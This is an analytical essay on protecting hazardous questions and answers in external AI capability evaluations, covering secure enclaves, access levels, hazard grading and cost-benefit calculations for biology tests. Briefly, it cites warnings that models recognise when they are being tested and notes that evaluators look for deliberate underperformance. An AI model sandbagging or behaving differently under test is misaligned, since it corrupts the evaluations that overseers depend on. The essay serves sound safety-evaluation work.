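Bucknall and colleagues argue that outside evaluation cannot work well unless both sides have privacy, and that current practice mostly neglects the evaluator's. One reason they give is that a leaked test on a subject such as cybersecurity could have large consequences for national security. Another is that a developer who knows the details of a test could cheat on it. Volkswagen fitted some cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. Bucknall and colleagues think the company probably needed detailed knowledge of the test to do this. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout, so it would not need to detect one.

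Evaluators accept weak protections because outside evaluations depend on voluntary agreements. A developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms loses nothing by refusing them and can still release the model. A right to decline lets the evaluator refuse too, but it then loses access to the model.

The simplest suggested remedy is a neutral intermediary that sees the whole test and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. For hazardous questions, another drawback is that one more organisation can read everything.

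Cryptography might protect an evaluator's questions better, but in 2025 Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on a cryptographic guarantee that an API's operator was not logging them. Researchers have used zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, to audit private models. But those methods protect the model and assume that its owner can see the whole audit.

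Special hardware has made the most progress. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts everything it holds in memory, using keys that never leave the hardware. It also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, so the developer and the evaluator can check the software before they send anything. The developer sends in the model, the evaluator sends in the questions, and neither can read what the other has sent. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would reveal only the final result to each side.

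In an early trial in 2024, UK AISI and Anthropic tested GPT-2, an old and weak model, on just five rows of a biology dataset. In November 2026, Trask and colleagues reported a much more realistic trial, using Google's proprietary Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, among other subjects. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI, encrypted the prompts, decrypted the outputs and had its own staff assess them. In the biology example, this arrangement would prevent exposure through the developer's logs, staff and future training data, because the developer would never hold a readable copy.

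The trial still required some trust in Google. Google could not run the model entirely on open-source code, so outsiders could not inspect some of the software in the enclave, a limitation AVERI knew about and accepted. Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published code, and Google's own services signed and verified the report on what was running. Enclaves are supposed to be safe unless the cloud supplier and the chip maker collude. Here the cloud supplier was also the model's developer, so AVERI was partly relying on the company it wanted to hide the questions from. A cloud supplier with no stake in the model would make the guarantee stronger.

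The hardware adds less than 5 per cent to the computing work, but legal agreements and code review take a lot of people's time. The largest models need many machines working together, and Trask and colleagues have not yet tried their procedure on such a setup. The procedure also suits a fixed list of questions better than the open-ended conversations that SecureBio's scientists hold with models. It gives no protection after the evaluator decrypts the answers, which can still leak if the evaluator's own storage is poorly secured.

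Enclaves also make it harder for a developer to notice a dishonest evaluator. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions that an evaluator might use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. In the enclave trial, both sides had to approve code before it ran, which limits what an evaluator can do but does not show the developer the questions.

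Some people want tests to be less private. Bucknall and colleagues quote staff at Anthropic who, after reading an audit by the organisation now called METR, realised that they could have helped it find more worrying behaviour had they known its methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can provide much of this help by giving evaluators better access and information. OpenAI, for example, already advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, which it can do without seeing the questions. Others want the public to be able to scrutinise evaluators. Bucknall and colleagues suggest two ways to allow this without exposing the questions. An accreditation body could approve evaluators that meet a certain standard, or openness could vary with the subject, with tests that rely on national-security information kept private and less sensitive ones made more open.

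### Deeper access gives better tests and more to protect

So far the evaluator has only sent questions and read answers. It may want more access, because a model's answers do not always show what it can do. Apollo Research (2026) warns that recent models have recognised that they were being tested and said so in their output, which could make the results unreliable. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They sort access to models into three levels.

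| Level | What the evaluator can do | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Question the model, including versions without safeguards, and read its reasoning | Minor updates, or models that pose little systemic risk |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also fine-tune the model on its own data and see the probabilities behind each word | Models with a significant jump in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and change the model's internal workings and examine its safety filters directly | Models with a very large jump, or when the decision to release depends on the test |

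Each level also gives the evaluator more information about the model. The evaluator should have at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and longer at AL3. SecureBio had only a week for GPT-5.5. More time allows a better test, but it also keeps logins open and hazardous files in use for longer. Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access makes leaks and theft more likely, but they think developers could offer AL2 now, with protections such as enclaves and non-disclosure agreements.

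Hurel and colleagues examine security risks in more detail, drawing on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Their Access–Risk Matrix sets types of access against types of security risk and rates most combinations high, medium or low. They rated permission to change a model's internal workings as the most dangerous type of access. Someone with it could remove the safeguards or plant a hidden weakness. Asking questions and seeing test data and results had the lowest ratings overall, although no type of access was free of risk.

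Evaluators should not be much reassured by the low weaponisation rating that the matrix from Hurel and colleagues gives to test data and results. Weaponisation here means use to cause real-world harm. The matrix, produced with Google's support, mainly covers threats to the developer's model, and the low rating is based on an attacker learning about a model's weaknesses. But a set of hazardous biology questions could help someone who never touches the model. The matrix rates the risk of accidental exposure as high for test data, which fits the biology example well. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and open to change.

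They also recommend controls for each risk and say who should be responsible for them. The developer is responsible for all the technical controls, while most of the procedures and contract terms are shared. This makes sense for protecting a model on the developer's servers, but the evaluator also needs technical controls, such as the isolated machine for its answer key. They do ask evaluators to have policies for storing, transferring and retaining transcripts, and they suggest that developers check an evaluator's security before granting access. An evaluator with hazardous questions could reasonably ask to check the developer's security in return.

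The three access levels also don't match the hazard of the test materials very closely. AL1 already includes a model without safeguards, which can produce the most dangerous answers in the whole engagement. At AL2, an evaluator who fine-tunes the model on biology creates a training dataset and a specially trained model, both of which could be hazardous. But seeing the probabilities behind a model's words can reduce the number of times an evaluator has to repeat a question, so deeper access might leave fewer hazardous answers in the logs, at least for multiple-choice questions.

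### Conditions for calling protections inadequate

The following conditions are a synthesis. They draw on SecureBio's principles and on the work of Bucknall, Hurel, Charnock, Trask and their colleagues, none of whom proposes this list. Protections would count as inadequate if any one of these were true:

1. The evaluator and the developer cannot name everyone who will be able to read the questions, answers or answer key, including cloud suppliers and outside graders.
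2. A single broken promise would be enough to release material that could contribute to severe harm.
3. Logins or stored copies have no end date, or nobody can confirm that the copies are gone.
4. The developer insists on having the answer key or question-by-question scores, and the correct answers are themselves hazardous.
5. The evaluator cannot safely store what the test will produce, including any specially trained model.
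6. The model has become more capable, or the access deeper, since the two sides agreed on the protections, and nobody has reviewed them.

The condition about a single broken promise is the most demanding. It would rule out sending openly hazardous questions through an ordinary API, where only the developer's promise prevents someone from keeping a copy. A test like SecureBio's virology questions would still be allowed, because leaking them would do much less damage. Applying the condition therefore requires judging how hazardous the content is, as well as how well people guard it.

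## How can the value of a test be weighed against the hazard it creates?

Poor protections matter less when a test's questions could do little harm if leaked, and an evaluator might accept some chance of a leak if the result could prevent a disaster. The evaluator therefore has to compare the good a test could do with the harm its materials could do. Simple arithmetic, even with invented numbers, helps show what would have to be true to justify running a test in full, changing it or refusing it.

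### Three options and what each is worth

The value of a test is the chance that its result changes a decision, such as whether a developer adds a filter or delays a release, times the harm this avoids. The hazard is the chance that the test materials reach someone able to use them, times the chance that this person uses them, times the harm the materials add beyond what the person could already do.

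Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a biology test leads a developer to close a gap that would otherwise lead to 1,000 deaths. *B* is then 10 lives. Suppose there is also a 3 per cent chance that the materials reach a capable person, a 4 per cent chance that this person uses them, and 10,000 extra deaths if they are used. *C* is then 0.03 × 0.04 × 10,000, or 12 lives.

The full test is worth *B* − *C*. A modified test that keeps a share *q* of the benefit and a share *r* of the hazard is worth *qB* − *rC*. Declining is worth 0. In the table, the modified test keeps 60 per cent of the benefit and 10 per cent of the hazard. In the last column, better protections cut the chance of a leak from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent, which lowers *C* to 2.

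| Option | Value | Weak protections (*C* = 12) | Better protections (*C* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | *B* − *C* | −2 | 8 |
| Modified test | *qB* − *rC* | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With weak protections, the full test does more harm than good, but a modified test is worth 4.8 lives, which an evaluator would give up by refusing outright. With better protections, the full test is the best choice and is worth 8 lives. Waiting for those protections is therefore worthwhile if the delay loses fewer than 3.2 lives. Delay can lose lives because the developer may release the model before the result arrives.

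The evaluator should switch from the modified test to the full one when the two are worth the same:

*B* − *C* = *qB* − *rC*, so *C* = *B*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *r*) = 10 × 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 4.4

Moving to the full test adds the remaining 40 per cent of the benefit, which is 4 lives, and the remaining 90 per cent of the hazard. This is worthwhile only if *C* is below about 4.4. If nothing else changes, that means the chance of a leak must be below about 1.1 per cent.

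Declining is best only if the modified test is worth less than nothing, which means that *qB* is below *rC*. In the example, *C* would have to exceed 60, five times its value under weak protections, whereas the full test stops being worthwhile once *C* passes 10. If the modification removes a larger share of the hazard than of the benefit, the evaluator can decide whether to decline just by checking whether *qB* is below *rC*. A modification that removed a larger share of the benefit would never be the best option, so the evaluator would have to choose between the full test and no test.

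An evaluator that refuses a test should therefore have looked for a milder version first, and found that none was worth running.

### Would the result change anything?

OpenAI already treats its GPT-5.6 models as highly capable in biology and safeguards them accordingly. Another test that confirmed this would not change the classification, so its benefit would have to come from informing some other decision, such as one to fix a particular weakness in the safeguards. A test's benefit can even be negative if a poor method makes a dangerous model look safe and the developer becomes less cautious.

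The closest published counterpart to this comparison comes from European law, which requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) ask how much testing a regulator may require of a developer. They judge how informative a test is by whether it reflects real conditions, detects meaningful differences between models, relates closely to the risk and follows sound measurement practice. A regulator learns very little from a test that every model passes. The paper then compares this information with the burden on the developer. If two tests are equally informative, only the less burdensome one counts as necessary.

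The same rule works for hazard. If a milder test is just as informative, *q* is 1 and *r* is below 1, so the milder test is better whatever *B* and *C* are. But Mougan and colleagues count only intrusion and resources as burdens, not misuse of the test materials. Counting misuse could change the ranking, since a short list of hazardous questions takes few resources to run but may be far more dangerous than a test that takes many.

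They also suggest starting with light tests and moving to heavier ones only if the results warrant it. One of their examples, HonestCyberEval, shows a model the section of code that contains a planted flaw. A model that still can't find the flaw is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only a weak sign of danger. An evaluator could likewise give its hazardous questions only to models that pass the mild ones, which would avoid creating hazardous logs for weak models. This would help little with the most capable models, though. GPT-5.5 scored higher than any of the specialists on SecureBio's virology test, so it would pass most screening tests and go on to the hazardous questions.

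### How much harm would a leak add?

The harm added is probably the hardest part of *C* to judge. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) offers some rules of thumb. Information is highly hazardous only if it gives someone significantly more capacity for harm than widely available information does. If a project needs several pieces of information, each piece is less dangerous the more of the others remain unknown. The hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous, and it may be practical know-how that scientists seldom write down. SecureBio's virology test covers why laboratory experiments go wrong, which is partly a matter of such know-how, so its answers may be more hazardous than the mildly worded questions suggest.

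The hazard also depends on who might misuse the information. Sharing something easy to discover adds little hazard if the concern is a few sophisticated groups, because they probably know it or could work it out. But if the concern is a large number of unskilled people, most of them may be unable to make even an easy discovery alone. An evaluator could estimate *C* separately for each kind of attacker and add the results.

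Lewis and colleagues compare cases in which scientists had to weigh the value of research against its hazards. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported that a genetic change to mousepox had produced a virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and the worst case was a release of vaccine-resistant smallpox, which could threaten civilisation. Lewis and colleagues think the reasons for publishing may therefore have needed to be stronger.

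In 2013, scientists reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin and withheld its genetic sequence because they believed no antitoxin for it existed. This also limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories received samples, their results contradicted the original claims and showed that an existing antitoxin worked. The secrecy had helped prolong an overestimate of the hazard. An evaluator that refuses a test could make the same kind of mistake, since the test might have shown that the model was less dangerous than people feared.

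An evaluator can check part of what people can already do by putting questions to public models. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology requests that models should refuse. The least cautious model gave substantive answers to 379, and six models together answered 388. A leaked log of similar answers might therefore add little. But *BioTIER* recorded only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct, and a log of correct answers from a stronger model could be much more useful to an attacker. That advantage may not last long, since SecureBio estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by around four months.

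Even correct information may not be enough to enable someone to cause harm. Marshall and colleagues describe an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. Novices attempted laboratory work relevant to virology, some of them with help from mid-2025 models. The researchers found no statistically significant overall effect, though the results suggested that the models helped with some individual steps. So many people in both groups failed to complete the work that a real effect would have been hard to detect, and models have improved a great deal since then. The study is a reason not to assume that every leaked answer leads to harm, but it's weak evidence about whether leaked logs from a current model would.

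Counting only added harm can also let total risk grow undetected if the baseline keeps moving. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) discusses this problem for developers who measure a new model's risk against a baseline such as their competitors' models. The same could happen with tests if evaluators excuse weak protections because some public model would answer the questions anyway, since each leak and each careless release would make the next one easier to excuse. One way to avoid this would be to fix the baseline at the start of a year and compare every test that year with it.

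### Grading the questions and answers

An evaluator with hundreds of questions needs a quick way to sort them by hazard, and the three sets of prompts in SecureBio's BioTIER offer one. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt required consensus approval after three rounds of review.

| Set | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Narrow topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as getting round the checks on DNA orders | Nobody, except specially vetted researchers who test safeguards |
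| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Legitimate research with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues designed the sets to judge models' refusals, but an evaluator could sort its own questions the same way. If most of the hazard lies in the questions that fit the top set, leaving those out would cut *r* sharply, but *q* would stay high only if the remaining questions could still change a decision. Developers have begun to use the sets too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the Beam model scored 64.6 per cent for refusing what it should, the second highest of 13 models. If an evaluator and a developer already accept the same grading, they have less to argue about when one wants to drop a question.

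The grading has limits. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that experts decide subjectively where one set ends and the next begins. The grading also applies to requests, while a leaked log contains answers, which may be wrong or too vague to use.

In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) score both the question and the model's answer. They rate the question's severity (*H*) from 1 to 5. If the model answers, they rate how feasible the answer would be to carry out (*E*) and how much risk it adds beyond public knowledge (*N*), each from 1 to 4. The harm score is *H* × (*E* + *N*) / 8, and a refusal scores zero. For a question of the highest severity, a complete and novel answer scores 5, while a vague answer that repeats public knowledge scores 1.25.

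To score new risk, they check how easily someone could find each claim in public sources and how hard it would be to put the claims together. An answer made entirely of public facts can therefore score high for new risk if the model has combined facts that are hard to put together. This helps counter the defence that everything in a test is already public.

Three doctoral candidates independently graded a sample of 173 queries, spending about an hour and a half on each. They agreed only moderately when they gave one overall score for harm, at 0.568 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they scored the parts separately, agreement rose to 0.811 for whether someone could carry out the answer and 0.768 for new risk. This supports breaking *C* into parts too, instead of asking experts how dangerous a test feels. But agreement doesn't show that the scores are accurate, and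 nobody can check them against actual attacks.

Li and colleagues also found that research agents, which search for information and plan their work, scored on average 32.3 per cent higher for harm than standard models. Logs of agent tests may therefore need stricter protections than logs of question-and-answer tests.

The two teams weighed the hazard of their materials differently. Li and colleagues released their dataset, including 2,400 hazardous questions, so that others could reproduce the work. SecureBio gives its prompts only to developers and verified researchers who apply. Marshall and colleagues also hide the name of one high-risk theme that most of the 52 models answered every time. They do publish each named model's refusal score to encourage developers to do better, although an attacker could use the scores to choose a model. Publishing the scores is easier to defend than publishing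 the prompts would be, because an attacker could find a permissive model by trial and error, but the prompts took experts to write.

### RAND's forms for hazardous findings

Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues (2025) set out a routine for making such judgements in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*. They work at RAND, an American research organisation, and wanted a way to decide whether to publish hazardous findings from RAND's own biosecurity research. Their literature search returned 438 peer-reviewed publications and 104 others, which they screened for relevance. They then consulted RAND experts, tested the framework's questions on invented scenarios in a tabletop exercise, and did dry runs on real projects.

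The result is a pair of forms with 26 questions. Researchers fill in the first form before a project is approved, usually in under half an hour. They say whether the work is likely to reveal a new kind of information hazard, create a new example of a known kind or make an existing one worse. If it might, they describe the information, the harm it could do, how severe that harm would be and who could cause it. They also propose ways to reduce the risk and explain how they plan to share the results. A separate part covers benefits, including those unrelated to security that would be lost if the project did not go ahead.

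Researchers complete the second form, which takes about an hour, within eight weeks of starting the project and no later than its midpoint. It covers in more detail how new and accessible the information is and who might use it. Researchers score the likelihood of misuse from 1 to 5. They also say whether anyone could prevent misuse, detect it early or trace who was responsible, although they may answer "I don't know". At the end of the project they fill in both forms again, to catch hazards nobody expected.

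Likelihood and consequence scores then place the project on a five-by-five grid. The possible outcomes are to proceed freely, to publish without the methods or sensitive data, to share results only with people who need them, or not to do the research. A project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 would go ahead, but its methods would stay private. The grid only guides the decision, and RAND's leaders also read the written answers and weigh the benefits.

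Much of this would suit AI testing. An evaluator could complete the first form before accepting a test and the last one after reading the logs, which may contain hazards that nobody predicted. The main gap is that Atanda and colleagues focus on what to publish. Three of their four outcomes let the research go ahead, assuming its findings are reasonably safe until released. An AI evaluator can't assume this when the developer's computers hold a copy of the questions and answers.

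Atanda and colleagues warn that grids of this kind work badly for small probabilities, because chances of 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent can fall into the same box. The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose misuse would add 10,000 deaths, and *B*, *q* and *r* are as before. At 0.01 per cent, *C* is 1 and the full test is worth 9. At 1 per cent, *C* is 100, the full test is worth −90 and the modified test −4, so the evaluator should decline. For unlikely but severe events, Atanda and colleagues recommend especially careful judgement, which may include calculating expected harm directly.

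### What if the numbers are wrong by a factor of ten?

Direct calculation needs probabilities that nobody knows well, because there are few past cases. Atanda and colleagues describe one from 2001, when al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after reading Western biomedical publications. The group built a crude laboratory and began growing bacteria, but never carried out its planned attack. The case shows that a group with bad intentions may well act on published science, but it isn't enough to establish whether the chance of a particular leak leading to harm is 4 per cent or 0.4 per cent.

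In the invented example, a tenfold error can change the answer. The columns below show the results if the chance of use is 0.4 per cent or 40 per cent instead of 4 per cent, with the original weak protections.

| Option | Chance of use 0.4% (*C* = 1.2) | 4% (*C* = 12) | 40% (*C* = 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test | 8.8 | −2 | −110 |
| Modified test | 5.9 | 4.8 | −6 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each option is the best choice in one column. If the three columns are equally likely, the full test is worth −34.4 on average and the modified test 1.6. The worst column dominates the average, which is one way to understand Lewis and colleagues' advice that uncertainty about a hazard usually calls for caution. They add that information that clarifies the hazard is very valuable, so an evaluator might benefit from spending a day checking what public models already reveal before deciding.

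But *B* is just as uncertain. If the chance that the result changes a decision is 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent, *B* is 100, and the full test is worth 88 even with weak protections. An evaluator that considered the worst harm a leak could cause, but not the worst harm an untested model could cause, would refuse tests too often.

Ziosi and colleagues regard cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, partly because it struggles with harms that nobody can quantify. They mention Robust Decision Making, a method from climate and disaster planning in which analysts try out each option across many plausible futures. Its value for frontier AI remains largely untested. The table applies the method on a very small scale, and the modified test comes out best because it does well in two columns and loses only 6 in the third. That result depends on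 the modification removing 90 per cent of the hazard. If it removed only half, the modified test would be worth zero at *C* = 12 and −54 at *C* = 120.

### Catastrophes and repeated tests

In an expected-value calculation, a one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths counts the same as the certain loss of ten lives. Many people would think the first much worse, because a society may not recover from a catastrophe. Leaks are also irreversible, while an evaluator that declines a test can often run it later with better protections. The evaluator could account for these concerns by giving catastrophic harm extra weight. If it counted each death in a catastrophe caused by a leak as five deaths, *C* would rise from 12 to 60, at which point even the modified test would have no net value.

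However, the test's benefits may deserve the same extra weight. Dangerous-capability tests are meant to prevent catastrophes, and a developer can't take back a dangerous model's weights after releasing them. If *B* and *C* both grow fivefold, the ranking of the options stays the same. Extra weight for catastrophe favours refusal only if the worst leak would do more harm, or be harder to reverse, than the disaster the test could prevent.

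Repeating tests increases the chance of a leak. If each test has a 0.5 per cent chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak over 50 independent tests is about 22 per cent. Running all 50 can still be justified if the benefit of each test outweighs its expected harm. But the fiftieth test of similar models is less likely to change a decision than the first, while its logs may be just as hazardous. Leaks can also do more harm in combination. According to the puzzle argument of Lewis and colleagues, a log that seems harmless alone could supply the last missing piece for someone who already has the others. An evaluator that assesses each test separately would miss this risk.

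### How would a fixed limit change the choice?

Other industries often set a limit on risk, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

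Suppose an evaluator refuses any test with an expected hazard of more than 1 life. With weak protections, even the modified test has an expected hazard of 1.2, so the evaluator declines and gives up an option worth 4.8. With better protections, the full test's hazard is 2, which is still over the limit, but the modified test's is only 0.2. The evaluator therefore runs the modified test, which is worth 5.8, instead of the full test, which is worth 8. A limit can thus rule out tests that seem worthwhile, however large their benefits.

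In return, a limit stops an eager evaluator from justifying a dangerous test by exaggerating its benefit. Koessler and colleagues list this protection against motivated reasoning among the advantages of limits, but they warn that limits may also encourage people to produce artificially low estimates of risk. An evaluator that wants to keep a client could put the chance of a leak at 2 per cent instead of 3, which would bring the modified test down to 0.8 and under the limit.

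Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, so Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk limits inform decisions but not determine them. They mainly suggest that developers use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds, then rely mostly on those thresholds, because capability is easier to measure than risk. Evaluators could similarly use a hazard limit to help decide how strict the protections should be for each grade of content. They can't measure *C* well, but they can check whether a login expires or whether one broken promise would release the most dangerous answers.

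The British nuclear limits also apply to a whole year, which suggests a way to deal with repeated tests. With a yearly allowance of 5 lives, an evaluator could run four modified tests at 1.2 each, but not a fifth. The allowance would give it a reason to choose the tests that gain the most for each unit of hazard. In the example, the modified test gains 5 lives for each one it puts at risk, while the full test gains only 0.8.

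An evaluator could also adopt two limits, refusing any test above the upper one and running any test below the lower one. For a test between them, it would first reduce the hazard as far as is reasonably practicable, then compare *B* with *C*.

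## How can a test be made safer, and what does the change cost?

In the worked example, the modified test kept 60 per cent of the benefit and 10 per cent of the hazard. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate those shares. They depend on what it changes, because different changes reduce different hazards and weaken different conclusions. The evaluator could drop the most hazardous questions, set a safer task that needs similar skills, test single steps of a longer procedure, keep the work on a computer, or move the whole test to a more secure site.

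### How close is the safer task to the dangerous one?

An appendix to *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) offers a way to compare such changes. It sorts test tasks by how they relate to the misuse the evaluator is worried about. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the American standards agency NIST, published the document as a second draft for public comment.

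| Relation to the misuse | Example | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Close match | An authorised attempt to break into a real computer system | Direct evidence about the dangerous ability |
| Safe proxy | Helping someone make a harmless agent that resembles a dangerous one | Similar evidence, if the safer task needs the same skills |
| Subtask | One difficult step of a longer procedure | A weak result suggests that the model would fail at the whole |
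| Similar skills | Watching how scientists use the model in ordinary laboratory work | Partial evidence, weaker the less alike the tasks are |
| Simpler task | General science questions | A weak result suggests that the model poses no significant risk |

The Institute calls a proxy task a "safe proxy" only if the change leaves the required skills the same. For chemical and biological tests, it considers close matches and safe proxies the most direct measurements, though safety, security and the need for a laboratory often make them difficult. It favours a safe proxy where the real task would be to make a dangerous agent. Its second-best alternative is to use subtasks, or other tasks that need similar skills.

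It says simpler tasks are of limited use in many biological scenarios, since the best models often match human experts on them. A simpler task is informative only when the model fails it, which strong models rarely do. The safest tests have therefore lost most of their value for evaluating the models of most concern.

### Leaving out the most hazardous questions

Dropping the most dangerous questions makes the question file less harmful if stolen and keeps the most dangerous answers out of the logs, but the evaluator can no longer tell whether the model knows the omitted material. This matters less if the remaining questions draw on the same skills, and two well-known tests differ a lot in this respect.

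The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a 2024 set of multiple-choice questions, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its makers filtered out sensitive material and released the rest publicly. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the tests that eight AI companies used. They found that WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in a textbook-like way and that many of its questions resemble a science quiz. By mid-2025, the best models were close to the top score.

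The filter may not be the main reason. Ho and Berg point out that WMDP was designed to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information, so practical laboratory work was never its focus. But a filter probably also moves a test away from practical work, because practical detail often makes a question both hazardous and realistic.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test also leaves out overtly hazardous material, yet Ho and Berg consider it much more informative than WMDP. Its questions test practical know-how, or tacit knowledge, and its makers tried to write ones that nobody could answer by searching the internet. Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Troubleshooting an experiment takes much the same skill whether the virus is harmless or dangerous, so SecureBio could leave out the dangerous cases and still have a hard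 and relevant test.

Questions of that kind need restricted access even when they contain no overt hazards. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) uses the virology test as one of eight sets of biology tasks and names only two, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, as publicly released. Some participants found questions from those two sets posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early. Keeping the virology questions private protects the validity of the scores as well as the content, but outsiders then have to trust that most of the questions are good.

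An evaluator that drops questions also ends up with a different test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a virology result for only 107 of 279 questions, because the other 172 need images, and warns readers not to treat it as a score on the complete test. Beam's developer had no security reason for leaving questions out, but it handled the change well by also reporting human experts' score on the same 107 questions, which was 21.1 per cent. An evaluator that removes hazardous questions should likewise recalculate the human baseline, since those questions may have been harder or easier than the rest.

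The loss is more serious if the aim is to test a developer's safeguards. A well-behaved model should answer mild questions, so the evaluator needs dangerous ones to learn whether the model would refuse them. The evaluator could reduce the hazard by recording only whether the model refused and deleting the reply, but it would then miss refusals that give away much of what the user asked for, as SecureBio saw with GPT-5.5.

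### Safe stand-ins for dangerous proteins

Two linked studies of protein design show what a safe stand-in can and cannot establish. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for sequences that encode dangerous proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) examined whether open-source AI design software could alter such proteins enough for the screening to miss them. The existing screening could not reliably detect the altered versions. The team worked with four DNA companies to develop and install patches that greatly improved detection.

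The researchers worked entirely on computers and never made the altered proteins. This removed the physical danger but left open whether the proteins would have worked, which matters because a protein that gets past the screening is useful to an attacker only if it works.

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, studied that question in the laboratory with harmless proteins. They found that a protein altered by the software might not keep its activity, even if its predicted structure was close to the original's. Predicted structure had been the main clue in the computer study to whether an altered protein might work, so that study alone could have made the danger look greater than it was. They concluded that the software could not yet reliably alter a protein so that it both stayed active and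 escaped screening. They also noted that testing such designs takes a lot of time, skill and money.

The computer study could not measure activity in the dangerous proteins it used, and the laboratory study measured activity only in harmless ones. To combine the results, a reader has to assume that dangerous proteins retain their activity after redesign no better than the harmless ones did. That may well be true, but neither study tests it directly. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that evaluators write down such assumptions, have scientific and national-security experts check them, and use several comparable tasks so that no conclusion depends on a single task.

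The revised abstract of the laboratory study also limits the finding to design models in common use in early 2024, when the work began. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, describe the finding as additional reassurance, and say only that the software "may not be effective enough" to defeat updated screening. They expect this type of screening to become less effective as design software improves. The word "reliably" leaves room for doubt because an attacker might need only one design that works, although finding it would mean testing many, and testing is the expensive part.

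Both protein studies reduced hazards in the research itself, but the screening study still had findings that could help an attacker. The team left so much out of its first submission to *Science* that the journal rejected it as too vague to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The published version uses tiered access, in which a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides case by case how much each applicant may see. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the team gave the non-profit an endowment to run the scheme permanently, and knew of no leading journal that had formally endorsed such an arrangement before. The 2026 follow-up study used the same non-profit to control access to its data.

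Tiered access preserves more of a study's value than vague reporting does, because a qualified sceptic can still check the work. But it needs staff and money for as long as the data remain hazardous, and few evaluators could promise that for every test.

Evaluators sometimes withhold details that would not help an attacker. Ho and Berg give the example of Anthropic's trial of whether Claude Opus 4 helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. People using only the internet scored 25 per cent, and Anthropic set one of its thresholds at five times that baseline, or 125 per cent, without reporting whether scores could exceed 100. Ho and Berg accept that secrecy about the marking scheme may be partly justified. But Anthropic could have published the range of possible scores, which readers needed to interpret the threshold, without revealing any biological information.

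### Testing the steps of a longer procedure

An evaluator can test parts of a dangerous procedure without asking for the whole. The test then never produces a complete set of working instructions, and a thief who steals the log of one step gets only that step. The evaluator has to store the logs separately, because a thief with all of them might be able to reassemble the procedure.

An evaluator who tests the steps of a procedure separately loses evidence about whether anyone could join them together. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 80 per cent of the time, it completes all five about 33 per cent of the time. That rises to 77 per cent if it gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, so a modest improvement on single steps can mean a large improvement on the whole procedure. Multiplying the rates can mislead, because a model that notices and fixes its mistakes will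 do better than the calculated rate, and one whose early errors spoil later steps unnoticed may do worse.

Failing a step is better evidence about the whole task than passing it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute says that weak performance on a subtask can strongly indicate that a model will not manage the whole complex task. This holds only if the step is unavoidable. An attacker who can buy the result of the step, hire someone to do it or use another method does not need a model that can do it.

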